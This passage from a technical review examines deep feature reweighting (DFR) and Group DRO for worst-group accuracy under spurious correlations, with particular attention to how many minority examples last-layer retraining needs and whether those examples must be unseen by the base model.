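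ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called *features*, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, the score for a whole image was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If the two contributions are nearly separate, reducing the weights on the background features removes most of the shortcut. Reducing them works only if the base model has learned usable core features.

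### The procedure

1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, run the reweighting set through the rest of the network and store the features.
3. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the reweighting set.
4. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
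5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these examples.
6. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the logistic regression minimises

$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ contains the standardised features of example $i$, $w$ contains the weights, $b$ is the intercept and $m$ is the number of examples. The L1 penalty $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The experimenter tunes only $C$, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values from 1 down to 0.01. They fitted the last layer on half of the validation data, chose the value with the best WGA on the other half, and then refitted on all the validation data. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images, so each refit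 uses 532 images, 133 from each of the four groups.

Most of the benefit comes from the balance of the data. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the data for ERM and in the data for retraining the last layer. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the ERM data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, WGA after retraining correlated above 0.9 with the WGA of an ordinary ERM network trained at the same ratio. Equal groups aren't always best, since WGA on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1.

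Subsampling balances the groups by discarding most majority-group examples. An alternative is to keep every example and draw from each group equally often. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the same validation data, WGA was 89.2% on Waterbirds and 67.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subsampling, to which they attribute the difference, because the alternative also used ten passes of gradient descent instead of ten averaged logistic regressions.

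### Thirty-two examples and 512 features

If the smallest group has eight examples, a balanced set drawn from four groups has 32. A ResNet-18, which is smaller than a ResNet-50, produces 512 features, so there are 16 times as many features as examples.

A classifier gets all 32 examples right if it satisfies $w \cdot z_i + b = y_i$ for each of them. These are 32 linear equations in 513 unknowns. If the examples are in *general position* (roughly, no example's features are an exact mix of the others'), the equations have a solution for any set of labels, even random ones. With the bias, 31 features would be enough. Perfect accuracy on the reweighting set is therefore no evidence that the last layer relies on the bird.

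Having more features than examples doesn't by itself ruin DFR. The standard Waterbirds benchmark has 532 images and 2,048 features, and DFR still reaches a WGA of 92.9%. With only a handful of examples, though, an irrelevant feature can more easily look useful. If all the features were independent noise, the best of 2,048 would have a correlation of about 0.15 with the label across 532 examples by chance. Across 32 examples, the best of 512 would reach about 0.5. A real core feature with a correlation of 0.5 would stand out in the larger set, but in the smaller one it would look no better than the best noise feature. Real features are strongly correlated with one another, which makes the problem milder than this calculation suggests.

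Many classifiers fit the 32 examples perfectly, and without a penalty the choice among them depends partly on when training stops. Gradient descent moves towards the max-margin classifier, but very slowly. Hill and colleagues retrained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps, and the layers still had not reached it. It is also unclear whether reaching it would help. The correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds and close to zero in CivilComments, but around 0.5 in CelebA.

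### What the L1 penalty and averaging can do

The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the last layer uses only a few features. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the layer without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell by 5.2 points to 87.7% on Waterbirds and by 2.3 points to 86.0% on CelebA.

The penalty is stricter when there are fewer examples, because the loss in the formula is a sum over examples. With balanced classes, every weight stays at zero unless at least one feature's correlation with the label exceeds $2/(Cm)$. The table gives this threshold for some values of $C$ that Kirichenko and colleagues tried.

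| C | Threshold with 532 examples | Threshold with 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 2.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 6.25 |

Because no correlation can exceed 1, the last two settings with 32 examples produce a classifier that ignores the image. At $C = 0.3$, the noise features with the highest chance correlations can enter the classifier. At $C = 0.1$, most of these are excluded, but so is a core feature with a correlation of 0.5. Using the original range of $C$ on a tiny reweighting set is therefore a different method from the one in the 2022 paper. With 32 examples, matching the threshold that $C = 0.03$ gives on Waterbirds would require $C = 0.5$.

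Tuning is also much cruder. Splitting each group's eight examples in half leaves four to fit the last layer and four to score it, so each group's accuracy can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Several values of $C$ will often tie, and when they don't, one unusual image can determine which value is chosen.

Averaging helps with a different problem. On CelebA, a single fit had a WGA of 85% and the average of three fits 88.6%, with little further gain from more. But the ten fits differ only in which examples they draw from the larger groups. In a dataset with groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392, every fit uses the same 16 minority images, together with a new draw of 16 from the 784 majority images. Suppose that the draw of majority images contributes a variance $V_{\text{maj}}$ to some weight, and that the accident of which minority images exist contributes $V_{\text{min}}$. The average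 of ten fits then has a variance of roughly

$$V_{\text{min}} + \frac{V_{\text{maj}}}{10}$$

More repeats shrink only the second term. If one of the eight waterbirds on land has the wrong label, all ten fits include the error. Averaging also undoes some of the sparsity produced by the L1 penalty, because a feature with a nonzero weight in any one fit will usually have a nonzero weight in the average.

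### Retraining more than the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether it helps to retrain more of the network on the same balanced validation data. In each case, they trained those layers from scratch.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

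The network that scored 35.6% started from random weights and had to learn everything about images from 532 examples, so its low score doesn't show how much updating every layer hurts. In a separate test, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned all of it on the balanced data. WGA was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR. That gap may partly reflect missing data, because this network never trained on the ordinary training sets.

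Keeping the old features protects against overfitting, but it also limits how much retraining the last layer can correct, so retraining the whole network can work better when there is plenty of data. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape rather than texture, using 1.2 million images with their natural textures removed. Retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on the altered images reached 81.4%.

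*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces part of this limit to the step that produces the features. Networks like ResNet average each feature over the whole image, so a single feature can respond to both the bird and the background, and the last layer can only keep or drop the mixture. Chew and Wang tested this on images with a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) above a photograph of an object (the core feature), and measured how much the prediction changed when they swapped the digit or the photograph.

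The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the change with ERM and 81.6% after DFR. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised this to 85.7%, still well below the 95.6% for a network trained on data without the correlation. Their own method, which learns which parts of the image to use before averaging, reached 95.2% when trained on 1,000 balanced examples. With 32 examples, it would presumably overfit more easily than a linear layer because it has more to learn.

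### How strongly to weight the rare class

An alternative to discarding majority examples is to keep them all and give the minority a larger weight in the loss. Weights have little lasting effect on data that a linear rule can separate, but retraining data are often not separable. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) worked out the best weight for non-separable data.

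Their model has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. There are $n$ examples, of which a share $\pi_+$ belongs to the minority class and $\pi_-$ to the majority class. A linear classifier minimises squared loss, with a weight $\rho$ on the minority examples. Both $d$ and $n$ grow without limit while their ratio $\delta = d/n$ stays fixed below 1. The usual choice for $\rho$ is $\pi_-/\pi_+$, which gives both classes the same total weight. Stromberg and colleagues proved that the two classes instead have equal error at

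$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}, \qquad \delta < 2\pi_+$$

This weight also minimises the error of the worse class if a larger $\rho$ always helps the minority and hurts the majority, as it did in their simulations. Written with the class sizes $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{n_{\text{maj}} - d/2}{n_{\text{min}} - d/2}$$

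So the rule is to subtract half the number of features from each class size before taking the ratio. The subtraction hardly changes the figure for a large class, but with even a few features it noticeably lowers the figure for a class of eight. The table applies the formula to classes of 392 and 8.

| Number of features | Best weight on the minority |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 49 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 8 | 97 |
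| 12 | 193 |
| 15 | 769 |
| 16 or more | No weight equalises the errors |

In the last row, the minority class does worse no matter how much weight it gets. With 512 features, the formula requires more than 256 minority examples.

Within the model, the best weight also beats subsampling. For example, when the minority share is 20%, there is one feature for every five examples and the class centres are 2 from the origin, the worse class has an error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling. But even an unlimited supply of majority examples helps no more than doubling the minority class before subsampling would.

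Kirichenko and colleagues found the reverse ordering on CelebA. But they had 2,048 features and only 182 validation images of blond men, which is far outside the formula's range if every feature counts.

The main uncertainty in applying the theory is whether to count every feature. Stromberg and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning a ResNet-34, which has 512 features, and retraining its last layer on as few as 20 examples. The tasks were to recognise straight hair in CelebA (21% of images) and to tell airplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with airplanes making up 9%. With only 20 examples, the formula would not apply if all 512 features counted. They instead used an effective dimension, the number of principal components that capture 99% of the variance in the features, which was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10.

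With those dimensions and 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 for CelebA, compared with the usual ratio of 3.8, and 21.5 for CIFAR-10, compared with 10.1. The larger weights lowered worst-class error on both tasks, though the CIFAR-10 result was noisy because 20 examples include only one or two airplanes. On CelebA with 1,000 examples, the formula and the usual ratio nearly agree, but neither matched the weight that worked best in practice.

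An effective dimension of 3 would be encouraging for DFR with a handful of examples, because a linear classifier in three dimensions cannot fit every labelling of 32 points. But principal component analysis ranks directions by variance. If the base model relies heavily on the background, the top three components may mostly describe backgrounds and could miss a weak core feature.

The theory also concerns classes rather than groups. When both classes are the same size, the formula gives a weight of 1 regardless of the number of features, so it changes nothing for DFR's balanced set of 32. Stromberg and colleagues note that their framework could cover group weights, but they didn't derive them.

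### Benchmark scores for DFR and Group DRO

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two methods on the four standard datasets in 2022. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, is in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM, WGA | Group DRO, WGA | DFR, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
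| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

DFR and Group DRO performed about equally well, except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO scored three points higher. DFR used group labels only for the validation data, whereas Group DRO also needs them for the training data.

Papers still reprint these numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, list Group DRO at 91.4% and DFR at 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.9% and 88.3% on CelebA, and 70.0% and 70.1% on CivilComments. They say they took the baseline scores from earlier publications, so the match with the 2022 results is not a replication.

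They also propose a different way to train the base model, followed by DFR-style retraining of the last layer. This method reached 93.1%, 89.3% and 78.7%, a clear gain only on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, four versions of their base model had WGAs between 69.0% and 81.2% before last-layer retraining and between 90.3% and 91.6% after. Kirichenko and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when DFR raised one base model from 24.1% to 88.0%. A base model's WGA is therefore a weak predictor of how well DFR will work on it, at least with a reweighting set of this size.

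Chew and Wang ran both methods themselves on six image datasets with a 95% correlation. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and gave DFR a balanced set of 1,000 examples. For Group DRO, they added those examples to the training data. The table shows accuracy over all minority examples together, so the scores aren't comparable with WGA.

| Dataset | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes (digits and objects) | 78.9% | 75.6% |
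| Spawrious (dog breeds) | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Waterbirds | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Spuco-Animals (four animal classes) | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| UrbanCars (car types) | 82.2% | 87.1% |

Group DRO was ahead on four datasets and DFR on two, but the gaps on Spawrious and CelebA were no larger than the variation between the three random seeds. On Waterbirds, a balanced set of 1,000 examples has 250 in each group, about thirty times the eight training examples per minority group that Delzer and Bender used. With eight, they found that Group DRO generally gave the stronger correction, although both methods had the same number of minority examples.

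## Does a network still learn the right features when the spurious correlation is nearly total?

DFR can only reweight features that the base model has already learned, so even a huge reweighting set would not help a network that had no features for birds. According to Hill and colleagues, last-layer retraining in general requires a base model that has learned both the core and the spurious features but puts too much weight on the spurious ones. When the shortcut is nearly perfect, training can reach a low loss while hardly using the core feature, so the base model may not meet this condition.

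In the usual test, called decoding, researchers train a base model under a strong spurious correlation, such as 99%, and then use DFR to retrain its last layer on plenty of balanced data. They compare its WGA with that of a network trained without the correlation. A high WGA means that a weighted sum of the features can recover the core feature. A low WGA is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can't use. With so much balanced data, the result is roughly a ceiling for DFR on that base model, and DFR could fall far below it with eight examples per group.

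### Waterbirds with the backgrounds removed

Kirichenko and colleagues first ran a simpler test that does not retrain the last layer. They made versions of Waterbirds that differ in how strongly the background correlates with the bird type, and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a uniform grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

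| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation (50%) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

At 100% correlation, the training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. On images with the backgrounds removed, the network still recognised the birds about as well as the other networks did. The network in the last row had never trained on images with backgrounds and scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, so a low score on those images isn't always due to a learned shortcut.

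The result also held when the task was to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. A network trained at 100% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

In a separate experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the standard training sets, trained base models on the rest, and then ran DFR on balanced data that included the removed examples. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, each fit of the last layer used 56 images per group, the size of the smallest group in the standard training set.

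### How much comes from ImageNet

All the image networks above were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the benchmark without pretraining and tried DFR on ImageNet features without fine-tuning them. The table gives WGA.

| Base model | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
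| Trained from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet features only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Without pretraining, DFR's accuracy on Waterbirds drops by 39 points to 53.9%, little better than guessing between two classes. On CelebA it drops by only about three points. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset size, since Waterbirds has about 4,800 training images and CelebA nearly 163,000. That is plausible, but they don't report results for a network trained from random weights on Waterbirds without the correlation, so the low accuracy could be due to the small dataset, the strong correlation or both.

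The third row affects how to interpret the grey-background test. ImageNet features alone reach 88.7% on Waterbirds, so the 94% at total correlation is mainly evidence that fine-tuning doesn't erase bird features the network already had. It is much weaker evidence that a network can learn such features from data in which the background always matches the bird. The distinction matters for Delzer and Bender's networks, which started from random weights and so had no bird features to preserve.

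Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found the same dependence on pretraining in a larger study. They applied DFR to ConvNext Large, a newer network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Worst-group accuracy was 94% when the features came from pretraining alone and 94.3% when the network was also trained on Waterbirds before DFR. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning.

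Training on the target data mattered more on MultiNLI. Retraining the last layer of the language model BERT gave a WGA of 37.4% before BERT had trained on the task and 73.8% after. The same architecture trained on the task from random weights reached only 45.4%, so the model needed both pretraining and task data.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy before DFR generally had higher WGA after it, and the relation was nearly linear. Using a better pretrained network is therefore a practical way to get better core features without collecting more minority examples.

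### Networks trained from random weights

ColorMNIST gives a cleaner test because the network is not pretrained. The dataset consists of handwritten digits in five colours, and the task is to assign each digit to one of five pairs (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). In training, each pair usually appears in its own colour. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for five passes through the data and measured WGA.

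| Correlation in training | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network can have a WGA of zero after ERM and still have learned fairly good core features. But the features get worse as the correlation becomes nearly total. At a 95% correlation, DFR is three points below the network trained without a correlation, and at 99.5% it is 14 points below.

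The last two rows are also the closest this experiment comes to a handful of minority examples. If a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images were held out, leaving 54,000 for training, then 270 images broke the correlation at 99.5%, or about 13 or 14 for each of the 20 minority groups. Including them in the base model's training data raised WGA after DFR by only three points compared with including none, with a standard deviation of about one point over three runs.

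The Dominoes dataset in the 2022 paper has two classes, unlike the ten-class version that Chew and Wang used. The spurious top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1. The bottom half comes from one of three tasks of increasing difficulty: telling a 7 from a 9, a coat from a dress, or a car from a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights for 500 epochs.

When the spurious correlation was 95% or 99%, decoding worked on all three tasks, nearly matching a network trained and tested with the top half of each image blacked out. At 100%, every base model had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 0%. Decoding still gave high WGA on the digit and clothing tasks but failed on the car and truck task (MNIST-CIFAR).

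To measure how much of this came from features learned for the core task, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a baseline network only to tell 0 from 1, then fitted its last layer to each bottom-half task. This network could not have learned the core feature, yet it reached 92.5% accuracy on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on cars and trucks. At 95% and 99% correlation, decoding from the ordinary base models beat the baseline on every task. At 100% correlation, it clearly beat the baseline only on digits, where it reached 99% accuracy.

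So the high score for clothes at total correlation may come from general shape detectors that any network trained on digits would have. ColorMNIST has no such baseline, and some of its 77.3% could come from these detectors too.

For cars and trucks, the base model learned the harder feature at a 99% correlation but not at 100%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of cars and trucks. If the experiment used all of them except the fifth set aside for validation or retraining, a 99% correlation left about 40 images in each minority group. The experiment didn't test minority groups between zero and 40 images, such as a group of eight.

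### How many examples the last layer had

All these tests trained the last layer on far more than a handful of balanced examples. The ColorMNIST validation set had roughly 240 per group, and for cars and trucks the reserved fifth would come to about 500 per group. The results therefore show that a network can learn core features despite a strong spurious correlation, but not that DFR could find those features with eight examples per group.

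When there are many groups, the count per group can also understate how many examples in each class break the correlation. Ten-class Dominoes has 100 combinations of digit and object, so the 1,000 balanced examples that Chew and Wang used come to ten per group, but each class had 100 examples, 90 of which broke the correlation. By comparison, with two classes and eight examples in each of four groups, each class has 16 examples, eight of which break it.

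Strong spurious correlation and scarce retraining data may also worsen each other's effects. *Freeze then Train* (2022), a theoretical and experimental paper on DFR, argues that a core feature is harder to amplify in the last layer when it makes up a small part of the learned representation. A weak core feature may still be usable with thousands of balanced examples, as on ColorMNIST at 99.5% correlation, but chance correlations could easily hide it when there are only 32 examples.

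### Why core features survive, and when they may not

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked how networks learn on artificial data. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a complicated rule that determines the label from one set of positions. The spurious feature is a simpler rule, applied to another set, that agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples. In one version, both features are parities, meaning products of the values at their positions, with ten positions for the core feature and four for the spurious one.

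A two-layer network with 100 hidden units, trained on a constant supply of new examples, eventually learned the core rule perfectly even when the spurious correlation was 99%. Up to a certain strength, the correlation made little difference to how long this took, but beyond that the time rose suddenly.

With unlimited data, a strong spurious correlation therefore delayed learning of the core feature but did not prevent it. One example in a hundred still broke the correlation, and each of these was new. In a fixed training set with eight examples per minority group, the network is trained on the same eight in every pass and can memorise them before it learns the core rule. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse performance on datasets of limited size.

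They also found that separate groups of neurons learned the two rules, and that retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious neurons. They reported a similar separation on image datasets. In Chew and Wang's Dominoes experiments, however, averaging over the image mixed the two kinds of feature. Before averaging, a feature's response at a single place in the image often depended almost entirely on either the digit or the object.

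This makes decoding from the last layer a conservative measure. The table compares the accuracy of DFR and Chew and Wang's attention method on the minority examples at a 95% correlation. The attention method starts from the same frozen convolutional layers as DFR but selects parts of the image before averaging.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Attention method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
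| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |

The extra points suggest that the network had core information that the last layer couldn't access. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) similarly reports that last-layer retraining is sometimes insufficient and that features from earlier layers are less sensitive to changes in the data, including when few examples from the new data are available.

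Chew and Wang improved both DFR and their own method on Spuco-Animals by training the base model with a loss designed to improve feature learning. But their experiments used correlations of 95% and 90%, so they don't test the range in which problems appeared on ColorMNIST and Dominoes.

The optimizer may also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained three-layer networks on similar artificial data with Adam and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then retrained the last layer to measure what the networks had learned. Core features were significantly easier to decode with Adam than with SGD, and spurious features were harder to decode. Kirichenko and colleagues used SGD for Waterbirds and Dominoes, so Adam might have improved their results, but experiments on artificial data alone can't establish that.

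Noise in the core feature sets another limit. The theory in *Freeze then Train* requires the core feature to leave much less of the label unexplained than the spurious feature does. Loosely, if the shortcut is right 98% of the time, the core feature has to be right considerably more often. A 7 or a 9 in Dominoes meets this condition because it determines the label. A faint sign of pneumonia on an X-ray may not, particularly if doctors disagree about the diagnosis.

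### Does Group DRO learn better features than ERM?

Group DRO trains the whole network, so it could learn better core features than ERM. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks trained with each method. If Group DRO's advantage came from its features, that advantage should remain after DFR retrains the last layer of both networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA), with early stopping for Group DRO. FMOW is a satellite image dataset whose groups are world regions.

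| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

After DFR, Group DRO's lead shrinks from 46.6 points to 1.7 on CelebA, and its lead of almost 22 points on Waterbirds becomes a deficit of about one. The gap is at most two points on every dataset. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO mostly learns a better last layer.

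Their results also indicate that long training mainly harms the last layer. Without early stopping, Group DRO had a WGA of 66.3% on CelebA and 68.5% on Waterbirds. DFR raised these to 90.4% and 88.2%, so the networks had kept most of their core features. Similarly, ERM without weight decay on CelebA had the lowest WGA of all the settings before DFR and the highest after it.

All the networks in this comparison were pretrained, and even the smallest training group had 56 examples. Group DRO might still learn better features than ERM when training starts from random weights, because it puts more weight on the examples that break the correlation, and does so while the features are forming. Chew and Wang's Dominoes result is consistent with this, since Group DRO beat DFR there by 3.3 points without pretraining. But they didn't retrain the last layer of the Group DRO network, so the lead could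 come from either its features or its last layer.

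## How many minority examples does last-layer retraining need, and must they be unseen?

The decoding tests retrained the last layer on plenty of balanced examples that the base model had never trained on. With ten minority examples per group, each example held back so that DFR can retrain the last layer on unseen data leaves one fewer to train the base model.

### Reused and unseen examples

Kirichenko and colleagues tried three combinations of reweighting set and base model. The first reuses examples from the base model's own training set. The second uses the validation set, as in their main experiments. The third uses the training set again, but with the base model from the earlier decoding test, which was trained without the minority groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for each.

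| Dataset | ERM | Reused training data | Held-out validation data | Training data, minority unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.5% |

On every dataset, retraining on held-out data worked better than retraining on reused data, but the two sets also differ in size. On CelebA, the reused set has more minority examples (1,387 blond men, compared with 182 in the held-out set), yet retraining on it still did 7.6 points worse. On Waterbirds, the held-out set has more (133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56), so size could explain the whole 2.7-point gap.

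The last column is a fairer comparison with reuse, because both take their minority examples from the training set. Withholding those examples from the base model gained about eight points on CelebA and CivilComments and 1.5 on MultiNLI, and made no real difference on Waterbirds. The paper reports that this variant beat reuse on all four datasets, but its Waterbirds figures are 89.9% for the variant and 90.2% for reuse. The base model was trained without any minority examples, so these gains are net of any harm that caused.

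Those networks were pretrained. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained from random weights, retraining the last layer on held-out data still beat retraining it on reused data on Waterbirds, by 53.9% to 45.4%. On CelebA, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

### How seen examples mislead the last layer

Suppose the base model has memorised a photograph of a gull in a wood. Its features for that photograph already point towards "waterbird", partly because of details unique to the photograph. A new photograph of a gull in a wood lacks those details, so its features may point towards "landbird". Fitting the last layer to the memorised photograph is therefore easier than classifying new ones correctly at test time.

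Let $f$ be the frozen part of the network, $\hat M$ a minority group in the reweighting set and $M_{\text{test}}$ the same group in the test set. If $f$ never trained on $\hat M$, and both sets are random samples from the same group, then $f(\hat M)$ and $f(M_{\text{test}})$ have the same distribution. If $f$ did train on $\hat M$, the distributions may differ. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds features along their two main directions of variation. The minority groups in the reweighting and test sets overlapped when $f$ had not trained on the reweighting examples, and were visibly separate when it had. The plot shows only two of 2,048 dimensions, on one dataset.

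Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, give more direct figures. Their method, CROIS, trains the base model with ERM on one part of the training data and then retrains the last layer on the other part with Group DRO. It is close to DFR, but uses Group DRO where DFR uses a balanced subsample. With 30% of Waterbirds held back, the base model had these accuracies before any retraining:

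| Minority group | Seen in base training | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 38 of 38 correct | 8 of 18 correct |
| Landbirds on water | 141 of 141 correct | 33 of 43 correct |

The network already classifies the seen examples correctly, so the last layer has no errors to correct, which is another case of loss saturation. Of the 18 unseen waterbirds, the network misclassified ten before retraining and none afterward.

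When Nguyen and colleagues instead reused the base model's training data, WGA on Waterbirds was 75.2%, compared with 89.6% for the 30% split. So about 17 unseen examples in the smallest group gave a higher WGA than 56 seen ones. Reusing training data also gave a lower WGA on CelebA (69.2% vs. 90.6%), MultiNLI (67.9% vs. 77.9%), and CivilComments (67.6% vs. 68.6%).

Memorisation may not fully explain this. Reuse hurt performance most on CelebA, yet the base model correctly classified only 46.3% of the blond men it had trained on and 35.5% of the unseen ones, so it had not memorised most of its training examples from that group.

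It is also odd that reuse lowered the Waterbirds result by 14 points here but not at all in the fairer of the two comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues. The way the last layer is fitted probably explains much of this difference. When they retrained on all the reused data, sampling each group equally often, they got 76.5% on Waterbirds, close to the 75.2% above. Full DFR, with its subsampling, L1 penalty and averaging, got 90.2% from the same data. They did not test which of these accounted for the improvement on reused data.

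LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that retraining the last layer on the whole training set barely changed WGA, which stayed less than two points from ERM on each of the four benchmarks. They balanced classes rather than groups. Retraining on a held-out part raised WGA from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. These held-out results are the best from four ways of splitting the data, which biases the comparison in favor of held-out data.

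### WGA with fewer minority examples

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the amount of worst-group data in the held-out set. They started from a group-balanced set and replaced worst-group examples with others of the same class, so the total size stayed the same. On CelebA, the balanced set has 92 examples from each group. Keeping 25% of the worst-group examples leaves 23 blond men and raises the number of blond women to 161, with the non-blond groups unchanged.

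They report percentages, which don't show how small some of these groups are. The counts below are calculated from the group sizes and their sampling rule, which gives 33 images per group for the full Waterbirds set. The two Waterbirds minority groups shrink together.

| Worst-group data kept | Blond men | CelebA WGA | Images per Waterbirds minority group | Waterbirds WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 62.8% | 1 or 2 | 53.5% |
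| 12.5% | 12 | 72.0% | 4 | 63.1% |
| 25% | 23 | 78.2% | 8 | 73.6% |
| 37.5% | 35 | 81.5% | 12 | 80.2% |
| 50% | 46 | 83.7% | 17 | 83.2% |
| 100% | 92 | 88.7% | 33 | 90.4% |

ERM without class balancing had a WGA of 44.1% on CelebA and 72.4% on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining with only five examples of blond men therefore raised WGA on CelebA by almost 19 points, though class balancing probably accounts for much of the gain, since blond people are the rarer class. On Waterbirds, eight unseen images per minority group brought WGA only to about the ERM level, and four left it nine points below that level.

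LaBonte and colleagues emphasize that the first quarter of the worst-group data provides most of the benefit, 67% on average across the four datasets. But the percentages in their table average 56%, and the percentage for Waterbirds is 7%. The main result comes from datasets where a quarter of the worst-group data is still dozens or hundreds of examples.

The table can't show how many examples DFR needs, because the groups become less balanced as the count falls. When a Waterbirds minority group has eight images, the majority group of the same class has 58, so the background still predicts the label for 88% of the set. DFR would have cut the majority groups to eight images as well.

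Nguyen and colleagues come closer to that case. They trained the base model on the full training set, then retrained the last layer with Group DRO on a small part of the validation set. When they used 5% of the validation set, the smallest Waterbirds group had seven images. The other counts are approximate.

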